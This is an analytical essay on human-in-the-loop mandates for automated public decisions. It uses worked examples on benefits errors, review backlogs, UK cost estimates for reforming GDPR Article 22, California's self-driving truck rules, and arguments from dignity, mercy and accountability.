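Criminal risk scores show how hard it can be to prove that a machine decides better than a person. Lobel includes COMPAS, the score in the *Loomis* case, among systems "proven safer, fairer, or more accurate", and says the evidence shows that such tools reduce racial bias overall. The news organisation ProPublica had reported what looked like significant racial bias in COMPAS, and several researchers disputed its analysis. Woods, who generally agrees with Lobel, says only that it is "far from clear" whether the scores are more biased than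 the judges they displace. That answers ProPublica's criticism but is far from proof that the scores are better than judges.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a different pretrial risk score. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the trial showed judges the score only in randomly chosen cases and compared their decisions. The score did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model of the time, reduced accuracy. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. It treats whether a machine would do better alone as a separate question.

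Lobel's child welfare example has a similar problem. She cites a study by Amit Haim that found algorithmic tools improved caseworkers' abilities and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. The caseworkers still made the decisions, so the study supports giving them the tools but provides little evidence on whether to remove them from the process.

### Which outcome counts

Even excellent data will not settle whether a human or a machine decides better if people disagree about what a good decision is. Suppose a risk score puts every defendant at either 60% or 20% risk of reoffending, and that it is calibrated for two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people get the high score, and in group B, 200 do. Among the people who would not reoffend, 200 of 600 in group A get the high score (33%), compared with 80 of 720 in group B (11%). A score means the same risk in both groups, but people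 in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to get a false alarm. Huq notes that a system generally cannot equalise all the common measures of false alarms at once, and that returning to human judges does not remove the conflict.

People sometimes disagree about which result is the error. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a language model since replaced by newer ones, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o followed precedent closely, while the judges were more easily swayed by sympathy for the defendant.

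If a good judge applies the rules, the machine won. But Posner and Saran, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Norton (2025), call the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also noticed that GPT-4o decided much as law students had, and took this as a sign that it was the worse judge. Similarly, a test that scores decisions against the benefits agency's income limit will count it as a mistake when a caseworker pays the claimant with the overdue wages. (Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi object more broadly that people and machines decide too differently for one simply to replace the other.)

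### Fewer systems or more

Green and Lobel both think that human reviewers often fail to correct the machine, and that requiring human review can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. But Green wants agencies to adopt fewer systems, while Lobel wants them to adopt more.

In the benefits example, caseworkers alone get 8,000 claims wrong, the system alone 5,000, and the system with overeager reviewers 5,350. Lobel and Green would both say that this review has failed. Under Lobel's principle, the agency would remove the reviewers, leaving 5,000 errors. Green would not let the agency use this review to justify the system, and if it had no better safeguard, the caseworkers would go back to deciding alone and make 8,000 errors. He would then need to justify accepting 3,000 more errors than the system makes alone. The system's errors might, for example, fall mostly on one group or be much harder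 for claimants to correct.

In practice, an agency may never have measured any of these rates. Lobel's proposed duty to automate would then lack supporting evidence, and Green's caution would be easier to defend. But better evidence would not end their disagreement about police facial recognition, because Green objects partly to the surveillance itself. Lobel thinks bans on the technology have drawbacks that lawmakers overlook, and that more complete data would often reduce profiling.

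## The argument from delay, backlog and cost

Some critics object to human-in-the-loop mandates even where reviewers improve decisions, because each review takes time and other people have to wait. They argue that routine review makes services slow and expensive, and that some people never get a decision because reviewers' time is scarce.

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency takes ten minutes to review a claim. Reviewing 100,000 claims a year then takes about 16,700 staff hours. The agency's ten caseworkers each spend seven hours a day on reviews and can together handle 420 claims a day. About 400 arrive each working day, so the caseworkers normally keep up.

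### How a backlog grows

Now suppose a large local employer closes, and claims double to 800 a day for three months (60 working days). The caseworkers can handle 420 a day, so the backlog grows by 380 a day and reaches 22,800. When claims fall back to 400 a day, the caseworkers can reduce the backlog by only 20 a day, so they need 1,140 working days, or more than four and a half years, to clear it.

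If the agency takes claims in order, someone who applies at the end of the surge waits about 54 working days for a review. Someone who applies two years later still waits about six weeks.

The recovery is slow because the agency has so little spare capacity. If it hires more caseworkers once the surge is over, the backlog clears much sooner:

| Caseworkers | Claims reviewed per day | Fall in backlog per day | Working days to clear 22,800 claims |
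|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 420 | 20 | 1,140 |
| 11 | 462 | 62 | 368 |
| 12 | 504 | 104 | 219 |
| 15 | 630 | 230 | 99 |

The mandate creates the need for reviewers, but the agency's staffing largely determines how long a backlog lasts. One extra caseworker cuts the time needed to clear the backlog by about two-thirds.

The agency could also avoid the backlog by shortening each review. If the ten caseworkers spent five and a quarter minutes on each claim during the surge, they could review all 800 a day. Waiting times would stay short, but the caseworkers would be less likely to notice a mistake.

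This makes it hard to answer both main complaints about review at once. One remedy for false assurance is to guarantee reviewers a minimum amount of time. If the law required fifteen minutes per claim, the same ten caseworkers could handle only 280 a day, and even in a normal year the backlog would grow by 30,000. A legislature that wants careful and prompt review of every claim has to pay for more reviewers. (It could also reduce the work, for example by letting the system approve claims alone and requiring review only of refusals.)

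### Whether review causes the wait

Removing a human step shortens the wait only if cases are queuing for that step. Suppose the agency must confirm each claimant's identity before the system decides, and the identity team can handle 410 claims a day. During the surge, claims pile up waiting for identity checks. The reviewers never receive more than 410 claims a day, so they never fall behind, and removing them would not speed up anyone's decision. Missing documents, old computer systems and staff shortages elsewhere can have the same effect.

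The comparison also depends on what the agency did before. If caseworkers used to decide every claim from scratch and spent an hour on each, the agency needed 100,000 staff hours a year. Automation with a ten-minute review saves five-sixths of that time. Under the mandate, the agency is slower than it would be with full automation, but still much faster than it was before.

Supporters of automation often cite total time saved, which is a poor measure of what a mandate would cost. Lobel's example is COIN, which JPMorgan Chase uses to interpret commercial loan agreements. It does in seconds what took legal professionals 360,000 hours a year. If the bank's lawyers spent a tenth of that time checking the program's work, it would still save 324,000 hours a year. To measure the cost of a mandate, one would have to compare the program with and without the required check.

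The same problem affects a much larger public estimate, cited in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The Department for Work and Pensions expects its algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to save up to £1.6 billion by 2030–31. These savings come from finding fraud, and the estimate does not separate out what the department would lose by having a person check each flagged case.

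Repealing a mandate might also save less time than its critics expect, because many organisations check their systems anyway. The ICO cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The answers are self-reported, and most uses of AI do not involve decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. Still, the results suggest that many organisations see some reason to check besides the law.

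An agency could test the argument from delay by recording when each claim enters and leaves each stage. It would then know how much of the wait came before the review, how much came from queuing for a reviewer, and how much was the ten minutes of review itself. If it also dropped the review for a random sample of claims, it could compare waiting times and errors with and without review.

### People who never join the queue

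Waiting times measure delay only for people who have applied. Some eligible people never apply, and a process that relies on individual applications can leave them with nothing even when its queue is short.

Lobel's example is the clearing of criminal records. Many American laws let people with old convictions clear their records, which can help them find work and, in some places, regain the right to vote. Under a petition system, people have to discover that they qualify, apply and wait for an official to consider the application. Under automatic clearing, the state searches its own files for people who qualify and clears their records without an application. Lobel cites the legal scholar Colleen Chien, who wants to move "administrative burdens from the defendant" to the state and its algorithms.

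Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50,000 people in a state qualify to have their records cleared and 5,000 of them petition each year. A court that can handle 5,000 petitions a year has no backlog and can report prompt service, but after the first year 45,000 eligible people still have their records. If all 50,000 had applied at once, the court would have needed ten years to handle their petitions.

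How much this reduces access depends on how many eligible people petition, and Lobel gives no figure. Her argument is strongest where the state's records are good and the test is simple, such as a certain number of years without a new conviction. If the records contain misspelled names or leave out how a case ended, an automatic search will miss people who qualify, and those people will still need a way to apply.

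Record clearing is also a better argument against requiring petitions than against human review. The state could use software to find the 50,000 people and then have a clerk approve each one, which would take about 8,300 hours at ten minutes each. Everyone who qualified could then get a decision from a person without applying. The clerk's review would add a cost, but the petition requirement is a larger barrier because people have to know about the right and ask for it.

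A similar argument applies to freedom of information. Lobel wants rules that require agencies to scan their documents and make them searchable, so that people can find more of them without a request. This would help people who do not know what to ask for, as well as those waiting for a reply.

### A human in every truck

In the benefits agency, a reviewer adds ten minutes to each claim. Requiring a human safety operator in a self-driving truck costs far more, because the operator must be there for the whole journey. On a ten-hour trip, she works the same ten hours a driver would have, so the company pays for the automation and saves little or nothing on labour. Lobel says American aviation rules have similarly held back drone delivery services by requiring drones to stay within a human operator's view.

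In 2023, the California legislature passed AB 316, which would have required safety operators in self-driving trucks. Its supporters said it would improve safety and protect the jobs of the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Lobel, he cited evidence that self-driving trucks improve safety and that a human override could make the roads less safe.

Newsom vetoed a nearly identical bill in September 2024. In the message Lobel quotes, he wrote that California could both protect workers and lead in technology, and that the bill's backers had not accepted his office's suggested amendments. He did not discuss in the quoted passage whether the trucks are safe.

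Lobel complains that the debate over these bills confuses safety with employment. The two aims justify different rules. If the operator is there for safety, the company should be able to remove her once the truck is safer without her. A mandate meant to protect jobs should keep her however safe the truck becomes, because her wage, which the company counts as the cost of the mandate, is what its supporters want to preserve.

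Lobel's evidence on safety is incomplete. She cites a federal estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. This shows a lot of room for improvement, but not how many of those crashes the software would avoid or how many new ones it would cause.

California has since chosen to require a safety driver on board heavy self-driving trucks only for the first stage of testing. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted its ban on heavy self-driving vehicles, as announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before deploying its heavy trucks commercially, a manufacturer must test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver on board, then for another 500,000 miles without one. It must also present a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. People stay involved after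 the driver leaves the cab, and the rules set standards for the remote staff who drive or assist the vehicles.

This limits the cost of the human requirement. A company with ten test trucks, each covering 500 miles a day, would finish the first stage in 100 days. Those 500,000 miles may or may not be enough to show that a truck is safe, but the company at least knows what it must do to remove the driver.

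On 5 August 2026 the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued California over the new rules. The union says the rules could eventually eliminate about 400,000 jobs, according to Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026). That is more than six times the number of truckers that supporters of the 2023 bill wanted to protect, so the two figures must count different groups of workers. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an op-ed from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the lawsuit, calls the union's new course "obstructionist". Days after the union asked for the repeal of the rules, the state gave the companies Aurora and Kodiak the first permits to test, without waiting for the court, as Popa reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

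### What the British government expected to save

In June 2021, a taskforce that British Prime Minister Boris Johnson had set up to find regulations to change after Brexit recommended removing Article 22 of the GDPR from UK law. It said the article made automating routine processes with AI "burdensome, costly and impractical", as Computer Weekly reported in *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections*. If ministers found removal too radical, the taskforce wanted them at least to permit automated decisions and end human review of them.

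The taskforce's main reason was that an organisation must keep a separate manual process for people who opt out of the automated one. This objection applies mostly to review on request, which takes much less staff time than routine review. If 1% of the benefits agency's claimants asked for a human decision and each decision took an hour, the agency would need 1,000 staff hours a year instead of 16,700. A small business might still find it expensive to keep trained staff for a handful of requests.

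Critics replied that the taskforce had ignored the article's purpose. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs a company that audits algorithms, told Computer Weekly that human oversight is "mainly about accountability and liability", because people harmed by automated mistakes often struggle to get redress. Panopticon's *TIGRR Warning*, a post on a barristers' blog, argued that removing the article would worsen the lack of accountability that the article addresses.

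The government later estimated some of the savings from reform, and they were small. Its assessment of the bill that became the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 in the UK, predicted that businesses would save about £4.7 million a year on legal advice about AI. The final version of the assessment, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), raises this to £6.9 million, but the ICO still used the earlier figure in March 2026. The final assessment gives a range of £0.7 million to £19.4 million for the AI measures as a whole.

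The £6.9 million is the department's estimate of what businesses would save on legal advice each year. The department estimates that 835,000 businesses use AI with personal data and that 13% of them do not find the regulator's guidance clear. It assumes that each of these spends £1,278 a year on legal advice, enough for four hours of a lawyer's time and two of a clerk's, which comes to £139 million in total. It then assumes that a fifth of this advice concerns the relevant questions about AI, and that the reform makes a quarter of that fifth unnecessary. The saving is therefore 5% of £139 million, or about £64 a year for each affected business.

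The estimate rose from £4.7 million because the department had previously counted only 564,000 businesses using AI in this way. Its assumptions about the reform's effect did not change. The department acknowledges that it had little data for these percentages.

The saving comes from businesses needing less legal advice because the law is clearer, chiefly on when the safeguards for solely automated decisions apply to profiling. Neither figure estimates what human review costs. The saving leaves out the staff hours an organisation might save by reviewing fewer decisions, and whatever people would gain from faster answers. It also covers only businesses, which excludes public benefits agencies.

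Most of the businesses in the calculation probably do not make solely automated decisions either. The ICO estimates that about 44,000 UK businesses do. If the department had applied its assumptions only to them, the estimated saving would have been about £0.4 million a year. The taskforce could answer that the law discourages other businesses from automating, and that the largest loss is the efficiency they never gain. The ICO cites a report that gives this some support, in which 37% of business leaders had no plans to adopt AI, largely because the regulations were unclear. But clearer rules might fix that without removing human review.

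An estimate of savings based on a business's legal bills also leaves out harm to the people its decisions affect. The ICO notes that when automated decisions go wrong, the harm often falls on those people instead of on the organisation. A business that stops reviewing refusals saves money straight away, but a wrongly refused applicant may lose much more than the business saved.

### A late decision or a wrong one

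A fast decision does not help a claimant who is wrongly refused payment. To decide whether human review is worth the wait, the agency has to compare the harm from delay with the harm from the errors that review prevents.

In the earlier example, caseworkers who corrected half of the system's errors and overturned 1% of its correct results reduced wrong results by 1,550 a year. Suppose, to favour review, that all 1,550 would have been wrongful refusals and that each would have left someone without a benefit for a year. Review then prevents about 81,000 weeks without payment. If 70,000 of the year's claimants qualify, delaying each of them by about six working days causes as many weeks without payment.

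By this measure, review is clearly worthwhile when the caseworkers keep up and most claims wait very little. It is much harder to defend after the surge. Until the backlog clears, the average claim waits about 27 working days, more than four times the break-even point. The agency would do better to hire temporary staff or suspend routine review until the surge has passed. Even a short delay would be hard to justify with the overeager reviewers from the same example, who added errors overall.

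The comparison treats a late payment as equal to a missing one. Review looks better if the agency backdates payments, because most people who wait eventually get their money, while someone who is wrongly refused and never appeals does not. But backdating cannot undo all the harm of delay, because a claimant who misses two months' rent may lose her home before the payment arrives.

Automation can also cause delays. The ICO describes how a fraud-detection system can wrongly flag a legitimate claimant, who may then face a long investigation and an interruption to her income. An agency that measured only the time to the system's first result would record her case as fast.

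## The case for keeping a person in each decision

Defenders of mandates think that critics such as Lobel and Huq, who would assign each decision to either a person or a machine depending on which makes it better, overlook much of what a person contributes. Some of the defenders' arguments still require the reviewer to judge well, because a caseworker who cannot recognise an unusual claim does not help the claimant. Other arguments would hold even if the caseworker were no more accurate than the machine.

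### What is new in this case

The first argument is based on individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can provide this. A system trained on past claims can only match a new claim to patterns in the old ones.

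Suppose the government pays every affected household a one-off grant after a flood. The automated benefits system has no past claims that include such a grant, so it counts the money as income and refuses people who qualify. A caseworker has never seen the grant either, but she can read the letter that came with it and ask whether the income limit was meant to cover this kind of money.

Huq would tell the agency to correct the system for everyone. The agency should do that, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the earliest claimants need a decision before the system is fixed. His better reply is that people generalise too. The caseworker probably understands the grant by comparing it to other payments she has seen. This is a fair objection to the strict definition of individual justice, but she may still be better than the system at noticing that a case doesn't fit the usual categories.

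Binns himself raises two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and fairness, and two caseworkers might well disagree about the flood grant. An organisation may also apply human judgment unevenly. If the agency gives a caseworker only the claims of people who complain, everyone else is still judged by the pattern. So if the agency owes every claimant individual justice, the argument supports routine review over review on request, but only if the review is thorough enough to find the unusual fact, which ten minutes may not allow.

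Even treating similar cases alike requires judging which cases are similar. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that in a structurally unjust society, an algorithm alone has too crude a model of which cases are similar. For example, two claimants may each have missed three appointments, one through carelessness and the other because the only bus to the office stopped running. A system that records only missed appointments will treat them the same. A caseworker could correct this one claim at a time, but the agency could also change what the system records, so the argument supports human control over design at least as much as human review of each decision.

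### What the data leave out

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the comparison between people and machines on which Lobel's case for automation rests. They accept that people are often biased, slow and inconsistent, but they think machines make a different kind of decision, so comparing the two means comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones".

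Turning a life into data discards information, especially people's reasons for what they did. Whatever is easy to measure also tends to become the goal. A law school might train an admissions algorithm to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and get a well-paid job. The algorithm would then undervalue applicants who would fail the exam once and pass later, and those who want to go into politics or low-paid public interest work. Even if its predictions were excellent, the school could still be choosing the wrong students.

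Solove and Matsumi also doubt that "accuracy" means much for some decisions. Whether a defendant committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for. A risk score may predict reoffending, but it cannot determine how much reoffending should matter, and a court that argues about the score's accuracy may neglect that question. The prediction is also hard to check, because whether someone reoffends depends partly on the sentence, including any training or education in prison.

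This argument is much stronger for sentencing than for benefits. If the law sets an income limit, most claims have a correct answer, and the 8,000 errors that caseworkers make on their own in the earlier example are real errors. The point about lost information is also weaker now that language models can read letters and interview notes. An agency no longer has to reduce a claim to a few numbers, although someone still has to decide how much weight to give those documents.

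Supporters of keeping a person in each decision add that human inconsistency can limit the harm of bias. If one of an agency's ten caseworkers refuses every self-employed claimant, a self-employed person has a nine in ten chance of avoiding her. An automated system with the same bias would refuse them all. Critics answer that an agency can also correct software everywhere at once. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, discusses a welfare system in Ontario that made 1,132 eligibility errors, affecting US$101 million in payments. The errors were clear in 2015, but he found little evidence of them in later auditors' reports and asks whether the government had fixed them. He also warns against romanticising human officials, whose reasoning is a "black box" too.

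This argument does not make Solove and Matsumi supporters of routine review. They accept that people often defer to algorithms, overlook the algorithms' errors, and make results worse when they intervene. They cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that the *Loomis* court requires had no significant effect on people's decisions. They also expect an official who departs from a score to face suspicion and demands for justification. If they are right, asking a judge to approve a machine's sentence would not restore what the machine left out. Their argument supports having the judge decide from the start and having people choose the goals of any system that assists her.

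### Judges who could be judged

Unlike the arguments so far, the one in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) holds even if human judgment is poor. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it matters that the person who judges could, in principle, be the person judged. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", but a machine can never be on trial. They connect this to self-rule, because citizens who judge each other are governing themselves, and they consider it one of the best reasons to keep juries.

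In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say this would be a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines produced better results in every respect. They also argue that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that a humane legal system needs mercy, which nobody could automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. If its purpose is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept themselves, a machine might serve that purpose by applying rules made by legislators who were subject to those rules. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to say that something is still missing, and people who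 don't share that intuition may not be persuaded. Mercy can also lead to unequal treatment, since some defendants will get a merciful judge and others will not.

If the argument works, it applies to every case of the relevant kind, so a right to appeal would not be enough. But it covers only "certain spheres" of judgment, with the criminal trial as the central example. It also seems to require that the person actually judge. A judge who signs whatever sentence the system recommends could one day stand trial herself, but that is valuable only if she exercises her own judgment. The argument from mercy seems to support a narrower mandate, because nobody needs mercy when the system's decision is already lenient. A legislature that cared mainly about mercy could require a human decision only before a punishment or a refusal.

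A related view is that a decision should come from someone who can answer for it. This does not by itself require a person in each case, because an official who controls how courts use the system could answer for a sentence instead of the judge who imposes it.

Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, argues that officials can answer for an automated decision without having made it. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. An agency could likewise explain what its system is for and show that it works as intended. This is a good answer to a claimant who asks whether the system is reliable, but a weaker one if she asks why it refused her. A thermometer reading is a fact about the food, while a refusal may combine many facts and a judgment about their importance.

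Coglianese thinks an automated state could lack empathy. He wants people to be able to talk to a human official, express their views and have someone acknowledge their situation. That is part of what defenders of mandates mean by dignity, but it doesn't require a reviewer for every claim. The benefits agency could let the system decide and use some of the 16,700 hours it now spends on review to meet with claimants who want to talk. The officials at those meetings would need some power to reopen decisions, or they would be like the powerless clerks that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues criticise.

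### A human right to a human decision

The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks international law may be moving towards the right that Huq rejects. His *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) traces that right to a 1978 French law that banned certain decisions about human conduct based solely on automated profiling. The idea then spread through European law and beyond. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and an African Union convention with a similar right came into force in June 2023.

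If this became a human right, everyone would have it regardless of their status or conduct, and states would have to protect people from violations by companies. Shany concludes that the right is "well on its way" to becoming one, because lawmakers justify it much as they have justified earlier human rights, by appealing to dignity and participation and to the dangers of arbitrary, discriminatory or unaccountable decisions. None of these reasons depends on human officials making fewer errors, although the concern about discrimination is weaker if an official discriminates as much as an automated system would.

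Shany's argument in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023) is mainly about how rights gain recognition. He calls his criteria mostly descriptive. They can show that legislators have given the usual kinds of reasons for a new right, but not that those reasons are good. Huq could accept Shany's whole account and still think the legislators were mistaken.

Shany (2025) explains in *How far can you go?* that the right to a human decision also fits poorly into existing treaties. The right to privacy is the obvious place for it, but replacing an official with an algorithm does not in itself intrude further into anyone's private life. In a case about the credit agency Schufa, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice connected Article 22 of the GDPR to the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection, but the court's judgment did not mention those rights. Shany thinks a human decision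 matters mainly for dignity, participation and fairness, which are difficult to fit under privacy.

States also agree on less than the shared name suggests. Their versions range from a ban to a right of appeal, as do the laws Green surveyed. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention forbids making significant decisions about people solely by automated processing without considering their views. (It had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed when Shany wrote in December 2023.) The benefits agency could comply with many of these rules by offering review on request, so they provide much less support for requiring a caseworker to approve all 100,000 claims.

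### The reviewer as a brake and a witness

Some defenders have the more practical concern that software can harm many people before anyone reacts. Langford cites a UN expert's report on Australia, where the government automatically issued half a million flawed debt notices, worth US$0.85 billion, to people on social security.

Requiring a person to approve each decision limits how fast an automated system's mistakes can spread, even if that person approves everything. Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags all 100,000 of last year's claimants for repayment. Without review, it could send every demand overnight. If caseworkers must approve each demand and can process 420 a day, only 4,200 people will have received one after ten working days, and their complaints may prevent the other 95,800 from being sent.

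Critics can reply that the agency could get the same protection by programming the system to send no more than 420 demands a day. That would be human control of policy, and it would cost almost nothing. The agency could also apply the limit only to demands for money, so that payments did not have to wait. Reviewers are therefore an expensive choice if their only purpose is to limit volume, although a manager in a hurry can raise a software limit more easily than she can hire 50 caseworkers.

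A reviewer may also notice that something is wrong with the system as a whole, even if she is only slightly accurate. Suppose a software fault affects 2% of claims, or about 42 of those the caseworkers review each week. If they overlook nine-tenths of the affected claims, they still find about four a week, and the agency can correct the fault for everybody if it properly investigates even one. This review is almost useless for correcting individual claims, but it works quite well as an alarm if someone listens to the caseworkers. It will probably miss faults that appear only in statistics, like the low scores for self-employed claimants in the earlier example.

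People outside the agency can also draw attention to errors. In Australia, advocacy groups set up a website that automated complaints about the debt notices and helped people organise against them. This is easier when victims know something has gone wrong. Someone who receives a demand for money she doesn't owe has a strong reason to complain, while someone whose application fails may assume she didn't qualify.

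Finally, an official can refuse to carry out a policy she thinks is unlawful or cruel, and can tell a court or a journalist about it. An automated system does neither unless its designers provide for it. But democratic governments also need officials to carry out the law, and Coglianese argues that automation can prevent the "slippage and shirking" that occur when thousands of people have to apply it. The discretion that lets one caseworker resist an illegal order also lets another ignore a legal one because she dislikes the claimants. Defenders of mandates accept some of this abuse so that officials can still resist illegal orders.

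An official's ability to refuse is worth little if she would lose her job for refusing. Khan describes a California bill on critical infrastructure that would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance targets that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations.

### Jobs and skill

Unions and labour advocates support mandates as a way to protect workers. Khan finds no clear evidence yet that AI is replacing jobs on a large scale, but she reports that unions see mandates as vital protection if it does. They also worry that workers who keep their jobs could lose the authority to use their own judgment, and eventually their skills and some of their pay.

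These concerns are a reason for laws that reserve whole tasks for people. An Illinois bill from 2026 lists nursing work that AI may not do, including assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. Rhode Island has passed a law that lets AI support mental health care but not replace its therapeutic functions. Routine review of AI results protects jobs but may do little for skill, because a caseworker who approves results all day gets little practice at deciding claims.

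Bhorat argues in *The Right To Be Free From Automation* that people become good at moral and political decisions by making them, and that a society that automates too many of these decisions will get worse at making them. He also raises the problem of power failures. If the benefits system went down for a month, the agency would need people who could decide claims without it.

An agency could preserve that ability without reviewing everything. If caseworkers decided one claim in twenty from scratch, at an hour each, they would spend 5,000 hours a year, less than a third of the time routine review takes, and would probably get better practice. But this would not satisfy a union whose main aim is to protect jobs, because the agency would need far fewer caseworkers. Lobel's complaint that the truck bills confuse safety with employment applies here too.

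### What the public wants

Defenders can also point to public opinion. The ICO reports that 91% of UK adults are concerned that computers could make important decisions without human input. It attributes the figure to *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), an online survey of 4,947 people by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July and August 2024.

A figure this high suggests that unease about automated decisions is widespread. That matters to a government even if the unease is mistaken, because people who distrust an agency may be less willing to apply to it or accept its decisions. But the figure doesn't show whether people's fears are justified or what they would give up to address them. Someone can worry about automated decisions and still prefer one to waiting six weeks. The figure also isn't evidence for routine review in particular, since a right to appeal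 might be enough to reassure many of the 91%.

Other questions produce quite different numbers. In late 2024, the research organisation NatCen surveyed a random sample of UK adults and found that 31% preferred humans to make and explain decisions, with older people more likely to say so. Many also wanted people to remain accountable for decisions made with AI, especially in justice and welfare. In DSIT's newer survey of about 30,000 people (2026), 77% were comfortable with how the government used data to make better decisions and deliver services. That wording included a benefit but no reference to removing the human.

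These results are compatible, because it is easier to express concern than to choose between options that each have a drawback. A more useful survey would ask people to choose, as the benefits agency must, between an automatic decision tomorrow, with a 5% chance of error and a right to appeal, and a wait of several weeks for a caseworker to check it and reduce that chance to about 3.5%.

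## Approving a system before use: validation and public justification

Some critics of routine review would require an agency to measure a system's error rate, and defend the system in public, before using it to decide real claims. Without that measurement, a claimant can't weigh a 5% chance of error against a wait of several weeks. Green has worked out a detailed plan for this kind of approval, which he calls institutional oversight because it controls whether and how an agency adopts an algorithm instead of checking its results one by one.

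### Green's two stages

The agency first writes a report justifying the system. In it, the agency must show that the use crosses no red line, meaning it isn't a use that would be unacceptable however accurate the system was. Green puts police facial recognition and predictive policing in that category. A benefits system would presumably pass.

The agency must also show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm. Green thinks this may be true of decisions that only require applying fixed rules or making a prediction, but not of those that require an official to balance conflicting goals or weigh a prediction against other considerations.

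The agency must then show that the algorithm is trustworthy. Tests must show that it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and that the agency can properly measure the outcome it predicts. Outsiders must be able to examine the code, the training data and how the developers built the algorithm. The tests must be stricter when the stakes are higher.

Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a table. This version adds three decisions as illustrations:

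| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is trustworthy for the stakes** | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so. *Example: applying an income limit to verified wage records.* | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. |
| **The algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: spotting undeclared income with a model trained on patchy records.* | People decide alone. *Example: sentencing with a risk score of doubtful accuracy.* |

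The agency could eventually automate its search for undeclared income if its data improved, but a court could never automate sentencing, because even a better risk score could only be used to help the judge. Lobel, who favors whichever decision-maker performs better, would object to that limit.

It can be hard to say whether a decision requires discretion. An agency that reads its income limit strictly will say that none is needed. An agency that lets caseworkers consider the limit's purpose, as with the claimant whose employer paid overdue wages all at once, will say that some is. Green accepts that many decisions fall between the extremes.

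The table also returns a decision to people when the algorithm is untrustworthy, regardless of how trustworthy those people are. Green partly addresses this by arguing that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to test how well they perform together. Developers would begin with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, to find out where people and the algorithm work badly together and what might fix it. They would then repeat the tests with the officials who will use the algorithm. The agency could adopt the system only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve and that the officials can do the checking expected of them. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the officials after adoption, for instance by looking for racial disparities in how they override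 the algorithm.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for the public, or a body answerable to it, to approve the report. One of Green's two models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a city department that wants surveillance technology to publish a report on the technology's uses and effects. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

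Council approval gives the public more power than notice and comment does, because a council can refuse. Under notice and comment, the agency still makes the decision, although a court may strike it down if the agency ignored the comments. The federal version is therefore closer to a right to be heard than to the approval Green says he wants.

### What validation has to measure

An overall error rate is not enough, because errors differ in kind. Suppose 70,000 of the benefits agency's 100,000 claimants qualify, and the errors in the running example divide like this:

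| Errors per year | Caseworkers alone | System alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying people refused | 2,100 | 2,800 |
| Non-qualifying people paid | 5,900 | 2,200 |
| Total | 8,000 | 5,000 |

The system makes 3,000 fewer errors overall but wrongly refuses 700 more people. An agency that cares mostly about wrongful payments would adopt it, while one that thinks a wrongful refusal is six times as bad as a wrongful payment would keep the caseworkers. People still have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error, but the test shows them the trade-off.

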